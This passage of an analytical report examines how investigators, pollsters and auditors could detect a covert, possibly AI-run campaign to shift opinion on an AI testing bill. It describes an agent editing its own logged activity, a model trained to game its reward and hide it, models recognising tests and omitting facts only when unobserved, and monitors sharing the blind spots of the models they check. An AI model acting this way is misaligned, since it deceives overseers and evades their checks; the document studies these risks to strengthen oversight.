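The operations in the cases above were exposed mainly through the first three traces, which come from having employees. Stored records are a better prospect for finding an AI that has none. An AI that plays a retired engineer for eighteen months has to keep track of what he has said, to whom, and what he should say next. The business that Anthropic exposed kept this information in a structured file. An AI without a human operator would need something similar, because a model doesn't remember earlier conversations unless some system stores them. Investigators who found such a file would have the whole list of personas at once.

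The developer's logs are useful only if they are complete and the model can't alter them. The agent in AISI's cybersecurity test edited its earlier public activity, so developers should store logs where no agent has permission to write. The logs also need review, and there are far too many for people to read. If the developer uses the same model to review them, or a closely related one, the reviewer may share the blind spots or goals of the model it is checking.

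Even when the AI has no staff, the people who spread its messages can help expose the operation. The Social Research Center's employees didn't know who they were working for, but they knew who paid them and what subjects they had to cover. The clinic manager who publishes an assistant's drafts could say which topics the assistant kept suggesting. Investigators could ask a sample of the bill's most active commentators where their material came from. Most would have nothing to hide, and if several gave the same unexpected answer, investigators would have a better lead than 10,940 flagged accounts.

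### Testing the search itself

Assessors can test investigators by planting operations and counting how many they find. This is fairer than counting the real operations they expose, since that number could rise either because the investigators have improved or because there are more careless operators to catch. The platform would agree to the test in advance, the personas would argue about something harmless, such as the best day for a town market, and the participants would have consented to a study of this kind, unlike the people the Zurich researchers studied.

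Suppose the assessor plants 20 operations and the investigators find six within six months. Their detection rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 12% to 54%. If they exposed 12 real operations over the same period, the true number would be around 40, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 100. That estimate assumes the planted operations are as easy to find as the real ones, and careful real ones may be harder to find.

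In the most useful version of this test for this campaign, people would run ten of the operations and an AI agent would run the other ten without daily human help, in a closed copy of the platform where the agent can't reach outsiders. If investigators found six of the first ten and none of the second, their record against Russia and Iran would be weak evidence that they could find a campaign run by an AI. The assessor should also record how long each discovery took. The Iranian journalists' earliest known article appeared fifteen months before OpenAI's announcement, and a legislature that learned of the campaign after the same delay would have three months left before its vote.

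## Telling a coordinated opinion shift from an ordinary one

If investigators can't find the operation, analysts might still notice its effect. They would have to establish that opinion on outside testing has moved, and then that a campaign moved it. Regular polls can establish the shift in a year or so, but not its cause, because opinion often drifts for ordinary reasons and a slow campaign would produce a similar trend.

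### How long a drift takes to show

Suppose support for the testing bill falls by 0.3 points a month, and a pollster interviews 1,000 new people every month. Each poll has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 1.6 points. That is five times the monthly change, so comparing one poll with the next reveals nothing. The analyst instead fits a straight line through the whole series. With n polls, the slope of that line has a standard error of

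1.6 / √(n(n² − 1) / 12).

By convention, the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when opinion is steady and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drift (80% power). Meeting both conditions requires a drift about 2.8 times the slope's standard error. With 14 monthly polls, that standard error is about 0.106 points a month, so a drift of 0.3 points a month is just large enough. Detection therefore takes about 14 months, by which time opinion has moved about 4 points and the vote is four months away.

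The table shows how other kinds of monitoring change the wait.

| Monthly monitoring | Polls needed | Movement by the last poll (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new people | 14 | 3.9 |
| 4,000 new people | 9 | 2.4 |
| 8,000 new people | 7 | 1.8 |
| The same 1,000 people each time | 9 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 new people, four related questions averaged | 12 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 new people, 40 separate questions, stricter threshold | 18 | 5.1 |

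Halving the wait by enlarging the samples takes eight times as many interviews. A panel, in which pollsters interview the same people repeatedly, needs far fewer. Most people give the same answer each time, so the lasting differences between them cancel out. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.8 between a person's answers in different months, which makes 1,000 panel members as informative as about 5,000 new people. But panel members drop out, and someone who answers questions about outside testing every month may start reading about it.

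Asking several questions helps if the campaign shifts the answers together. Averaging the answers to four related questions, such as whether outside tests find real faults and whether developers can test themselves, removes some of the noise. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the answers. Watching 40 unrelated questions produces false alarms. Even if opinion is steady on all of them, about two will set off an alarm at the 5% level, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A threshold strict enough to bring that chance back to 5% delays detection to the eighteenth poll, when the legislature is about to vote. Rerunning the test every month also adds false alarms, so analysts should choose their questions and checking dates in advance.

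Assuming a drift of 0.3 points a month also makes detection look too easy. The starting estimate for this campaign was a shift of about half a point on a 100-point scale over eighteen months. If support for the bill fell that slowly, detecting the change with a monthly poll of 1,000 people would take about five and a half years. A drift that polls can detect before the vote is therefore probably too large for the campaign to have caused alone, unless it works through an assistant that much of the public uses.

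Most alarms would come from real changes with innocent causes. Suppose that 10 of the 40 questions are drifting at 0.3 points a month, one because of the campaign and nine for ordinary reasons. After 14 polls at the 5% level, the analyst should expect between nine and ten alarms, with the campaign causing fewer than one of them on average.

### What moves opinion without a campaign

Americans' acceptance of same-sex relationships is a useful benchmark because the change was slow, large, and closely studied. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) tracks it using the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The share of people who said such relationships were "not wrong at all" was 11.8% in 1973 and had barely changed by 1990. It then rose by 1.2 points a year until 2004 and 1.9 points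 a year after that, reaching 58.3% in 2018.

The fastest stretch averaged about 0.16 points a month, roughly half the drift assumed for the testing bill. The monthly poll of 1,000 would have needed about 22 months to detect it. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, explains that even this pace is unusual because most people's core attitudes settle as they become adults. But few people have settled attitudes toward outside testing of AI models, so a faster drift on the bill wouldn't be suspicious in itself.

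Generational replacement explains part of the change, as younger, more accepting people replaced older ones. Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute about 8 points of the rise between 2002 and 2018 to replacement and about 21 to people changing their minds. At that rate, replacement would move opinion by less than a point in eighteen months. Their method can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and period, so the split is approximate.

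Steady overall opinion does not rule out a campaign. In their results for 1973 to 1991, replacement raised acceptance by nearly 5 points, but people who changed their minds lowered it by almost as much. Opinion on the testing bill could likewise look steady because a campaign was offsetting growing support.

Events and new experiences also change minds. As American opinion on same-sex marriage shifted, more gay people came out to friends and relatives, the public argument moved from religion and morality to civil rights, and some states legalized same-sex marriage. Kranjac and Wagmiller don't claim to know how much each contributed. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) used repeated interviews with the same Americans between 2008 and 2016, because surveys that questioned different people each time had made the causes hard to separate.

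Opinion can also react to policy. Political scientists compare the public to a thermostat because when the government tightens a rule, some people who wanted it tighter are satisfied and stop asking for more. Opinion can also move in the same direction as policy. Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, list rival theories of how a court ruling or new law affects attitudes. According to Kranjac and Wagmiller, Flores and Barclay found that residents of states that legalized same-sex unions were much more likely to become more accepting than to become less accepting. But Ofosu and colleagues found that hostility rose after federal legalization in some states that hadn't passed their own law.

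Cues from political leaders matter most on technical subjects, where voters have little else to go on. If a party's leader came out against the testing bill, her supporters might follow within weeks. Such cues could produce a drop concentrated in one party, like the recent one in support for same-sex marriage. Support in Gallup's polls rose from 27% in 1996 (Fortune, 2026) to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% by May 2026 (Star Observer, *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*). Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55% to 37%, while Fortune describes the views of Democrats and independents as largely stable.

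Pollsters interviewed 1,001 adults for the 2026 poll, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026). If the earlier polls were about the same size, the 6-point drop is nearly three times its standard error, though measuring from the peak slightly exaggerates the drop. Opinion has very probably moved. The polls don't show whether Republican leaders caused the change, followed it or had nothing to do with it.

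### Designs that could identify a cause

To learn why opinion moved, researchers need to compare people who came into contact with a possible cause with similar people who didn't.

| Design | Data it needs | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by exposure | Who saw the messages, and the same people's opinions before and after | Platforms, newsletter services and AI developers; pollsters | People choose what they read |
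| Staggered product release | Dates and places of each release, with local opinion | AI developers; pollsters | Regions differ in other ways |
| Randomized holdout | A randomly chosen group that doesn't get the product, and later surveys | AI developers and platforms | Has to start before the exposure |
| Tracing an argument | Dated copies of public texts and, ideally, chat logs | Newspapers, parliaments, platforms and AI developers | The earliest known use may not be the source |

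Comparing people by exposure is the easiest method to attempt after the fact. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how exposure to Russia's 2016 campaign related to Americans' attitudes and voting. For the testing bill, suppose support falls from 60% to 52% among readers of the retired engineer's newsletter and from 60% to 57% among similar people who don't read it. The newsletter might have caused the extra 5-point drop, or people who were already losing faith in regulators may have been more likely to subscribe. Researchers can check this if they have data on people's opinions from before they subscribed. If support was already falling faster among future readers than among everyone else, the newsletter accounts for less of the difference.

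A staggered release avoids some of that self-selection. Suppose a new version of an AI assistant reaches the north of the country in March and the south in September. If opinion shifts in each region when the new version arrives, a single national event is an unlikely explanation. However, the developer may have launched in the north first because, for example, its customers there are younger, and younger people's opinions may move differently. Analysts also need enough interviews in each region to date the shift.

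In a randomized holdout, some people are randomly chosen to go without the product. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment from 2023. According to Bocconi University, the researchers recruited nearly 5,000 active American users of X and randomly gave each of them either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions on current issues in a conservative direction but didn't change their party identity. PsyPost gives the size of the shift as 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which would be about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale if opinions have a standard deviation of 25.

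Turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the effect. The University of St.Gallen explains that users kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to. This may also be why a study of the 2020 election, conducted with Meta, found no measurable effect on attitudes when it turned Facebook's algorithm off. An assessor therefore shouldn't conclude that a product had no influence just because switching it off changed nothing. Measuring that influence requires a holdout group set aside before launch.

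If the comparison group gets last year's version of the same AI assistant and both versions are slanted against outside testing, the experiment will find no difference. Some of the group should therefore get another company's assistant or none. Even then, people in the group will hear the campaign's arguments from friends who use the assistant being tested, so the result will understate the effect.

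Tracing an argument means finding who used it first and how it spread. If the claim that outside tests "only raise false alarms" appeared in an AI assistant's answers months before any newspaper or politician used it, the assistant is a more likely source. If a trade association had already been printing the claim for ten years, the assistant may have learned it from that material. Public archives often lack private chats and deleted posts, which only developers and platforms can provide.

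None of these designs shows that anyone intended the effect, because a feed or assistant that moves opinion may have picked up its slant by accident in training.

### What language models already do to wording and views

Experiments show that writing assistants can influence people's opinions without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 participants wrote about social media's effect on society. Some had an assistant configured to suggest text favoring one side, which influenced both what they wrote and what they later said they believed.

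*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two larger experiments, with 2,582 people, that found much the same. In one, participants wrote about standardized testing in schools while an assistant suggested phrases in its favor. Afterward, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. That is roughly 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, about the same shift as a full conversation with a leading AI persuader produces. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, and the suggestions had more effect than a plain list of the same arguments.

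The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand. Warning participants about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterward. Most thought the suggestions were balanced. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) partly explains this, based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. People spend much of their effort judging the assistant's ideas instead of producing their own, yet feel in full control because they can always edit the text.

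The experimenters slanted these assistants on purpose and measured opinions soon after. The results show what a biased assistant could do to the clinic manager's opinions as he drafts his posts, but not that the assistants people use today push the public in one direction, or that the effect lasts.

The evidence on wording comes from real life and covers far more people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated with data up to April 2026) analyzed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT favors. ChatGPT reached everyone at once, so the researchers had no late-adopting region for comparison. Instead, they estimated each word's expected use from words that had followed a similar trend before the release but that ChatGPT doesn't favor. Just over a year after the release,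 "delve" was about 44% more common than expected in science and technology podcasts. When the researchers tried 28 earlier dates as imaginary release dates, the average trend for the words ChatGPT favors was flat.

"Delve" later fell below its expected level, as people came to recognize it as an AI word and newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained elevated. In an accompanying experiment, 496 people played a short picture game with a chatbot that used particular synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". Afterward they used the chatbot's word in 58% of their descriptions of new pictures and the alternative in 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern.

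AI wording has also appeared in parliamentary texts. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on texts from 2014 to 2021 and AI-written versions of them, then applied it to later UK written statements and Swedish motions.

| Share flagged as AI-written | UK, 2021 | UK, early 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
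|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The 2021 figures are essentially false alarms, since hardly any politicians had access to such models then. The Swedish rise is convincing, but the British figure for whole texts probably rests on fewer than ten statements. The share of British paragraphs flagged rose from 2.4% to 3.5% in 2022, though ChatGPT was not released until the end of that year, so ordinary changes in parliamentary language may explain a little of the later increase. Suvanto and colleagues searched for disclosures of AI use and found none.

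### Why shared wording doesn't show intent

People who use the same assistant will tend to sound alike without coordinating. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults gave an AI model their views on political propositions and could then edit the paragraph it wrote to reflect their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. Forty citizens could therefore send the clerk similar letters opposing the testing bill, even if each had a different reason.

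A phrase that people take as a sign of AI can also be older than the technology. British MPs said "I rise to speak" 635 times in part of 2025, against 231 in the period that DESIblitz (2025) uses for comparison. A Labour MP told PoliticsHome that he and his team treat the phrase as a sign of ChatGPT. He is probably right about many speeches, but Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* notes that MPs have used the phrase in the House of Commons for almost 200 years. AI wording doesn't point to one political side either. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports no significant differences between parties.

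Suppose a stock phrase appears in 50% of the campaign's submissions and 40% of honest ones written with the same assistant. The phrase is then weak evidence either way, because finding it in a submission raises the odds that the campaign wrote it by only 25%, and not finding it lowers them by only about 17%.

A shared omission is more informative. An assessor could give several companies' models the same full test report, ask each for fifty short articles on the hospital story, and count how many leave out the faults the testers caught. If one model omits them in 40 of its 50 articles and the others in about 10, that model has a slant. The test wouldn't show whether the model was pursuing a goal or had picked up a habit in training, but its developer should correct the slant in either case.

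### The cost of watching opinion

An anonymous poll intrudes little on the public's privacy, and members of a panel agree to take part. The causal designs are more intrusive. A comparison by exposure links what a named person read to what that person thinks about regulating AI, and a government with that file could use it to find its critics. People who knew the file existed might also stop reading or saying unpopular things. Independent researchers should therefore do the matching, with participants' consent, publish only totals and delete the linked records afterward. Neither the ministry behind the bill nor a company the bill would regulate should hold those records.

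False accusations also do harm. Suvanto and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI detectors are biased against neurodivergent writers and people writing in a second language. A clerk who used a detector to set aside "suspicious" comments on the testing bill would silence some of those people first.

An honest movement can also look like a campaign. In 1996, about a quarter of Americans supported same-sex marriage. Activists worked for decades to change that, the case for it came to center on civil rights, and millions of people changed their minds, a few in every hundred each year. A monitor built to detect slow, steady shifts in opinion would have flagged this change. Calling it an influence operation would have given opponents a reason to ignore arguments that deserved an answer. In the debate over the testing bill, a group of patients who had waited eleven weeks for a diagnostic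 tool could face the same charge. Supporters of testing could face it too, if the campaign accused them of being bots.

Analysts can reduce this danger by claiming only what their evidence supports. Polls are enough to show that support has fallen 4 points in 14 months. To say that it fell further among people randomly given this assistant, analysts need a holdout group that wasn't given it. To say that someone secretly organized the shift, they need evidence of concealment from accounts, payments or logs, however suspicious the chart looks. Supporters of the bill can publish the faults that the testers caught without waiting for that evidence.

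## Detecting persuasion in private chatbot conversations

Publishing those faults helps only the people who come across them. Someone who asks a chatbot about the testing bill gets an answer that no other user sees, and the answer may leave the faults out. Note writers can't correct it, no feed ranks it, and outside investigators have no post to trace. The developer can read it but has its own interest in the bill.

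### How many people ask, and what they ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, but few use them for election information. According to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed that October did so. Of these, 71% were checking claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

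The shares are even smaller when researchers count conversations instead of people. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, from the newsletter freesystems, found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of those conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public transcripts, using a broad definition that includes government forms and benefits. Users asked for information or an explanation in about 65% of the political messages, and stated or argued an opinion in 9%.

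Half a percent can still be a lot of messages. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If the same share of those were political, that would be about 90 million a week. This estimate gives only a sense of scale, because the half-percent figure comes from Claude conversations.

The low share of advice is reassuring to anyone worried about chatbots telling people how to vote. But a model could still influence opinion on the testing bill by giving explanations that leave out what the testers caught. The counts may also miss relevant conversations. If a clinic manager asks why a diagnostic tool arrived late, a classifier would probably not label the question as political, because it is about health care or purchasing.

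### Instructions, sources and the model itself

Persuasion can enter a chat through the chatbot's instructions, the sources it reads, or the model itself. A misaligned AI could use any of these routes, and each leaves evidence in a different place.

Instructions are the simplest case. A trade association could put a chatbot on its website, built on a commercial model, and tell it to stress delays whenever someone asks about outside testing. Visitors wouldn't see those instructions, but the company running the model could. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans using its products for mass campaign messages about a candidate, party or ballot measure. That ban doesn't cover the testing bill, although OpenAI said in 2025 that it would restrict lobbying as well. An outsider can also ask the association's chatbot and the ordinary model the same questions and compare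 their answers.

Seeding the sources requires no access to the chatbot. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual assault. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day. IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) reports that researchers from Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. The fact-checking site Lead Stories published a rebuttal on October 21, after the real person whose name the video used said the man in it was someone else.

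Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. So did the AI Overview in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter. A bare "yes" to NewsGuard's question would have been literally true, since the video did contain an accusation, but voters needed to know that the accuser was fake.

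Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots. It may just have filled a data void, a subject on which reliable sources haven't yet published anything. Chatbots had repeated planted claims before. Lawfare describes a March 2025 NewsGuard test in which ten leading chatbots repeated claims from a Russian network of about 150 websites as fact a third of the time.

A less dramatic case from the same month is closer to the campaign on the testing bill. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined 37 websites that praised candidates, nearly all of them Democrats. Ten posed as local news outlets. One of these, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. The sites' articles linked to voting records and real news reports, so a fact-checker might have found little to correct. Whoever ran the sites hid their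 own identity and the connection between the sites, all but one of which had been registered within the same eight minutes.

NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions, and it cited the network in 19 of its answers. When NPR asked about five city council candidates who had little other coverage, ChatGPT cited the network every time. Gemini never cited it in any of its answers, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots often answer the same question differently, so the exact counts would probably change if the test were repeated, but the gap between the two products is too large to be luck.

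Like a council race, the testing bill is an obscure subject, so after a year of op-eds, forum answers and newsletters, the campaign's material could be most of what a search finds. Blocking known bad sites wouldn't help much against material on respectable sites, and may not help much even against material on the bad ones. In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers with those sites in the search results from 30 of 34 to one. Claude still agreed with the false claim about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to show a modest improvement.

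### What researchers have found in the models

A model may favor one side even when its sources are balanced and it has no hidden instructions. Citing laboratory studies, Badouard (2026) writes in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that chatbots influence people more by how they select and present information than by imitating a human companion. This kind of bias is hard to see in a single answer.

Each of a chatbot's answers might be defensible alone, with bias appearing only across many of them. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers in pairs. They gave models the same request about opposed subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. Another model checked the answers for 38 techniques, including selective caveats and uneven emphasis. On a scale where 100% means both subjects get the same tone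 and framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest of the commercial models, at 47.4%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 25.2%.

The low scores don't prove that the models are pushing anyone in one direction. Obama and Reagan did different things, so a fair answer about one won't mirror a fair answer about the other. GPT-5.5 graded all the models, including itself, though the ranking held up with other judges.

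Whether a model seems to lean politically also depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and found the usual tilt to the left. When nine leading models had to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, the tilt disappeared. Two of the nine voted "No" on 83% to 94% of the proposals, regardless of which side had made them. Such a model would oppose the testing bill too, and an auditor could easily mistake its bias toward the status quo for a persuasion campaign.

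Human readers do notice a political lean in ordinary answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's won less approval than they could have. Answers written to satisfy both sides got over 90% of the approval that one-sided answers got from their own side. This is good news for developers, but as with crowd notes, both sides can approve of an answer that omits the decisive fact.

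Flattery is a different problem because its direction changes with the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations between six AI systems and scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed this identity in small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with users on every side, Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without agreeing with them, and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with every kind of user.

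Pure flattery wouldn't help the campaign on the testing bill much, because it would reassure the bill's supporters as much as its opponents. But it could make opinions harder to change. Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University warns in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

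No audit has caught a deployed assistant secretly pursuing a political goal. The best evidence on whether an audit could comes from models that researchers deliberately tampered with. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what to look for. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but the fourth team had roughly the access that journalists and most academics have today.

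### What each check would miss

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts that ask matched questions | Uneven treatment of comparable subjects | Behavior that depends on knowing the user |
| Long conversations with simulated users | Answers that change with the user | Months of memory, and kinds of people nobody scripted |
| Transcripts donated by users | What a chatbot told real people | People who don't donate, and omissions they didn't notice |
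| The developer's anonymized summaries | Patterns across millions of real chats | Small groups, and anything the developer didn't count |
| Random comparison of model versions | What a new version changed | A slant that both versions share |

It matters that simulated users have apparent political views, because a test account without any would have missed most of what Timoneda found, including a change between two releases of Grok. The older release accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer one accommodated only conservatives. An average bias score could have stayed the same across the two. However, the simulated users revealed their politics within a few messages, whereas the retired engineer's readers might have used the same assistant for two years with its memory switched on.

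Donated transcripts record real conversations, but the people who donate them aren't typical. In Zu's data, politics appeared in 18.7% of conversations that users shared by public link, compared with 3.3% of those collected from consenting users of a free ChatGPT service. Zu also analyzed only what the users wrote. Checking the chatbot's answers for omissions means comparing each one with the factual record, which takes far more work than sorting messages by topic.

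Developers' summaries avoid the selection problem because they cover all users. The Claude data were detailed enough to show that holding a primary raised a state's share of political conversations by about 20%. But the data label an answer "an explanation" without indicating whether it was fair, and Anthropic withholds data on any group so small that its members could be identified.

Comparing versions is the easiest check for a developer, which can send a random share of users to the new model anyway. Suppose 40% of the old model's answers about outside testing mention a fault that testers caught, but only 30% of the new model's do. About 350 relevant conversations in each group would usually be enough to detect the drop, without surveying users' opinions. But the developer has to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively.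 Earlier user trials had looked good because people liked the flattery.

### An audit in which every answer is true

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant two questions about the hospital's diagnostic tool and compares the answers with the full record.

| Question | Facts in the answer | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| How did the outside test go? | The tool reached patients eleven weeks late. One alarm proved harmless. | The testers caught real faults. A contract dispute took up half of the delay. |
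| How did the developer's own test go? | It took two weeks. It found three minor problems. | It missed the faults that outsiders caught. The developer never published the results. |

A fact-checker would pass both answers, but all four missing facts would help the bill's supporters. Any summary leaves things out, so one pair of short answers proves little. The auditor therefore repeats the questions for 40 products. For each product, a panel of the bill's supporters and opponents agrees beforehand on which facts are important and which side each one helps.

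In 28 of the 40 pairs, the assistant omits a larger share of the facts that favor outside testing than of the facts against it. The reverse is true in eight pairs, and the shares are equal in four. If the assistant had no lean, a split at least this uneven against outside testing would occur about once in 1,700 times.

To find out where the lean comes from, the auditor can turn off web search, paste the full record into the chat and ask again. If the lean disappears, the sources probably caused it. If it remains, she should look at the model or its instructions. To check whether the model simply favors the status quo, she should also ask about a proposal to abolish outside testing in a country that already requires it. A model with only that bias would favor keeping the testing.

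The panel's list is the weakest part of this design. It can't include facts the panel has never heard of, and it counts a decisive fault and a minor delay equally, so a model that mentioned every trivial fact but omitted the essential ones would look fair. The panel could address the second problem by marking two or three facts per product as essential and counting those separately.

### When the model recognizes the test

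An audit is informative only if the model behaves the same way for the auditor as for everyone else. Suppose a model omits an essential fact in 60% of real conversations but in only 10% of conversations it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The auditor will find omissions in 20% of test conversations (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%), a third of the true rate.

Models can distinguish tests from real conversations fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Current models are considerably more capable, so a defender should assume that they will recognize a stiff, questionnaire-like prompt as a test.

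Audits of a model's political bias can be distorted even when the model has nothing to hide. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that part of the measured slant comes from the model fitting its answers to what it infers the questioner would like to hear, and that the leftward lean collapses when the user is openly conservative. Academics who audit a model with a questionnaire may therefore get answers tailored to academics.

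Auditors can make tests less obvious by starting from real conversations that users have agreed to share, with the spelling mistakes and unrelated questions left in. They can also ask the developer for the omission rate in real traffic on the same subject. If the rate is 20% in the audit but 60% in real chats, the model may be behaving differently when tested, which is more alarming than either rate alone.

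### Who checks the monitor

That comparison depends on the developer checking its own traffic, much as OpenAI runs its own evaluation of political bias. The monitor would also be a model, so it might share the blind spots of the model it checks, as might happen when a model monitors the logs of AI agents.

An outside auditor can measure how well the monitor works. With the developer's help, she adds 200 invented conversations about an old controversy to the monitor's queue, 100 that omit an essential fact and 100 that include it. If the monitor flags 70 of the first group and five of the second, it is useful. If it flags 70 and 60, it is reacting to the subject rather than the omission. As in the test of AI note writers, the assistant should write some of the slanted conversations. The people running the monitor shouldn't know which conversations are invented, and human readers and another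 company's model should check a sample of the monitor's verdicts.

A monitor that only follows links would miss some of a chatbot's sources. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

### Rules and company commitments

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that deliberately hid the testers' findings might count as using such techniques. Proving that a weaker testing rule then significantly harmed somebody would be much harder, and the ban may well not cover a slant that arose by accident in training.

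The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess "harmful manipulation" as one of four specified risks, and the definition covers large populations, important decision-makers and influence over many turns of conversation. Badouard reports that French and European authorities are also recruiting data specialists to develop new ways of auditing chatbots.

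The three leading developers treat manipulation differently in their safety frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. It lists this as a misuse risk, so the main concern is people who use a model to manipulate others. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and left it to usage rules, investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no persuasion threshold either. Anthropic deals with persuasion mainly in the "constitution" it writes for Claude, which treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

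One advantage of a threshold like DeepMind's is that crossing it triggers extra safeguards. But it measures how far a model can move people when someone tries to make it persuasive, so an assistant could leave the same fact out of a million ordinary answers without crossing it. OpenAI's behavioral standard, under which ChatGPT shouldn't "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge [users] in a particular direction," fits the hospital story better, but it lacks an outside check on whether the model complies. Without setting any new standard, regulators could require companies to let an auditor run the matched test on each major release and publish the results.

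### How much of a private chat anyone needs to see

The privacy risks of matching people's reading to their opinions are even greater with chats, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and doubts about their employers.

A broad slant shows up in averages, so nobody has to read a named person's chats to find it. The developer can count, inside its own systems, how often answers about outside testing mention a fault, and release only the totals. The totals are better evidence than individual transcripts, because each transcript would look innocent on its own.

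Averages across all conversations don't reveal persuasion aimed at a small group. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about outside testing in a month, and the assistant slants only the 300 that involve legislators' aides. Even if it omits the essential fact from all 300, the overall omission rate rises by at most 0.3 percentage points. A privacy rule that hides small groups would also hide the aides' conversations.

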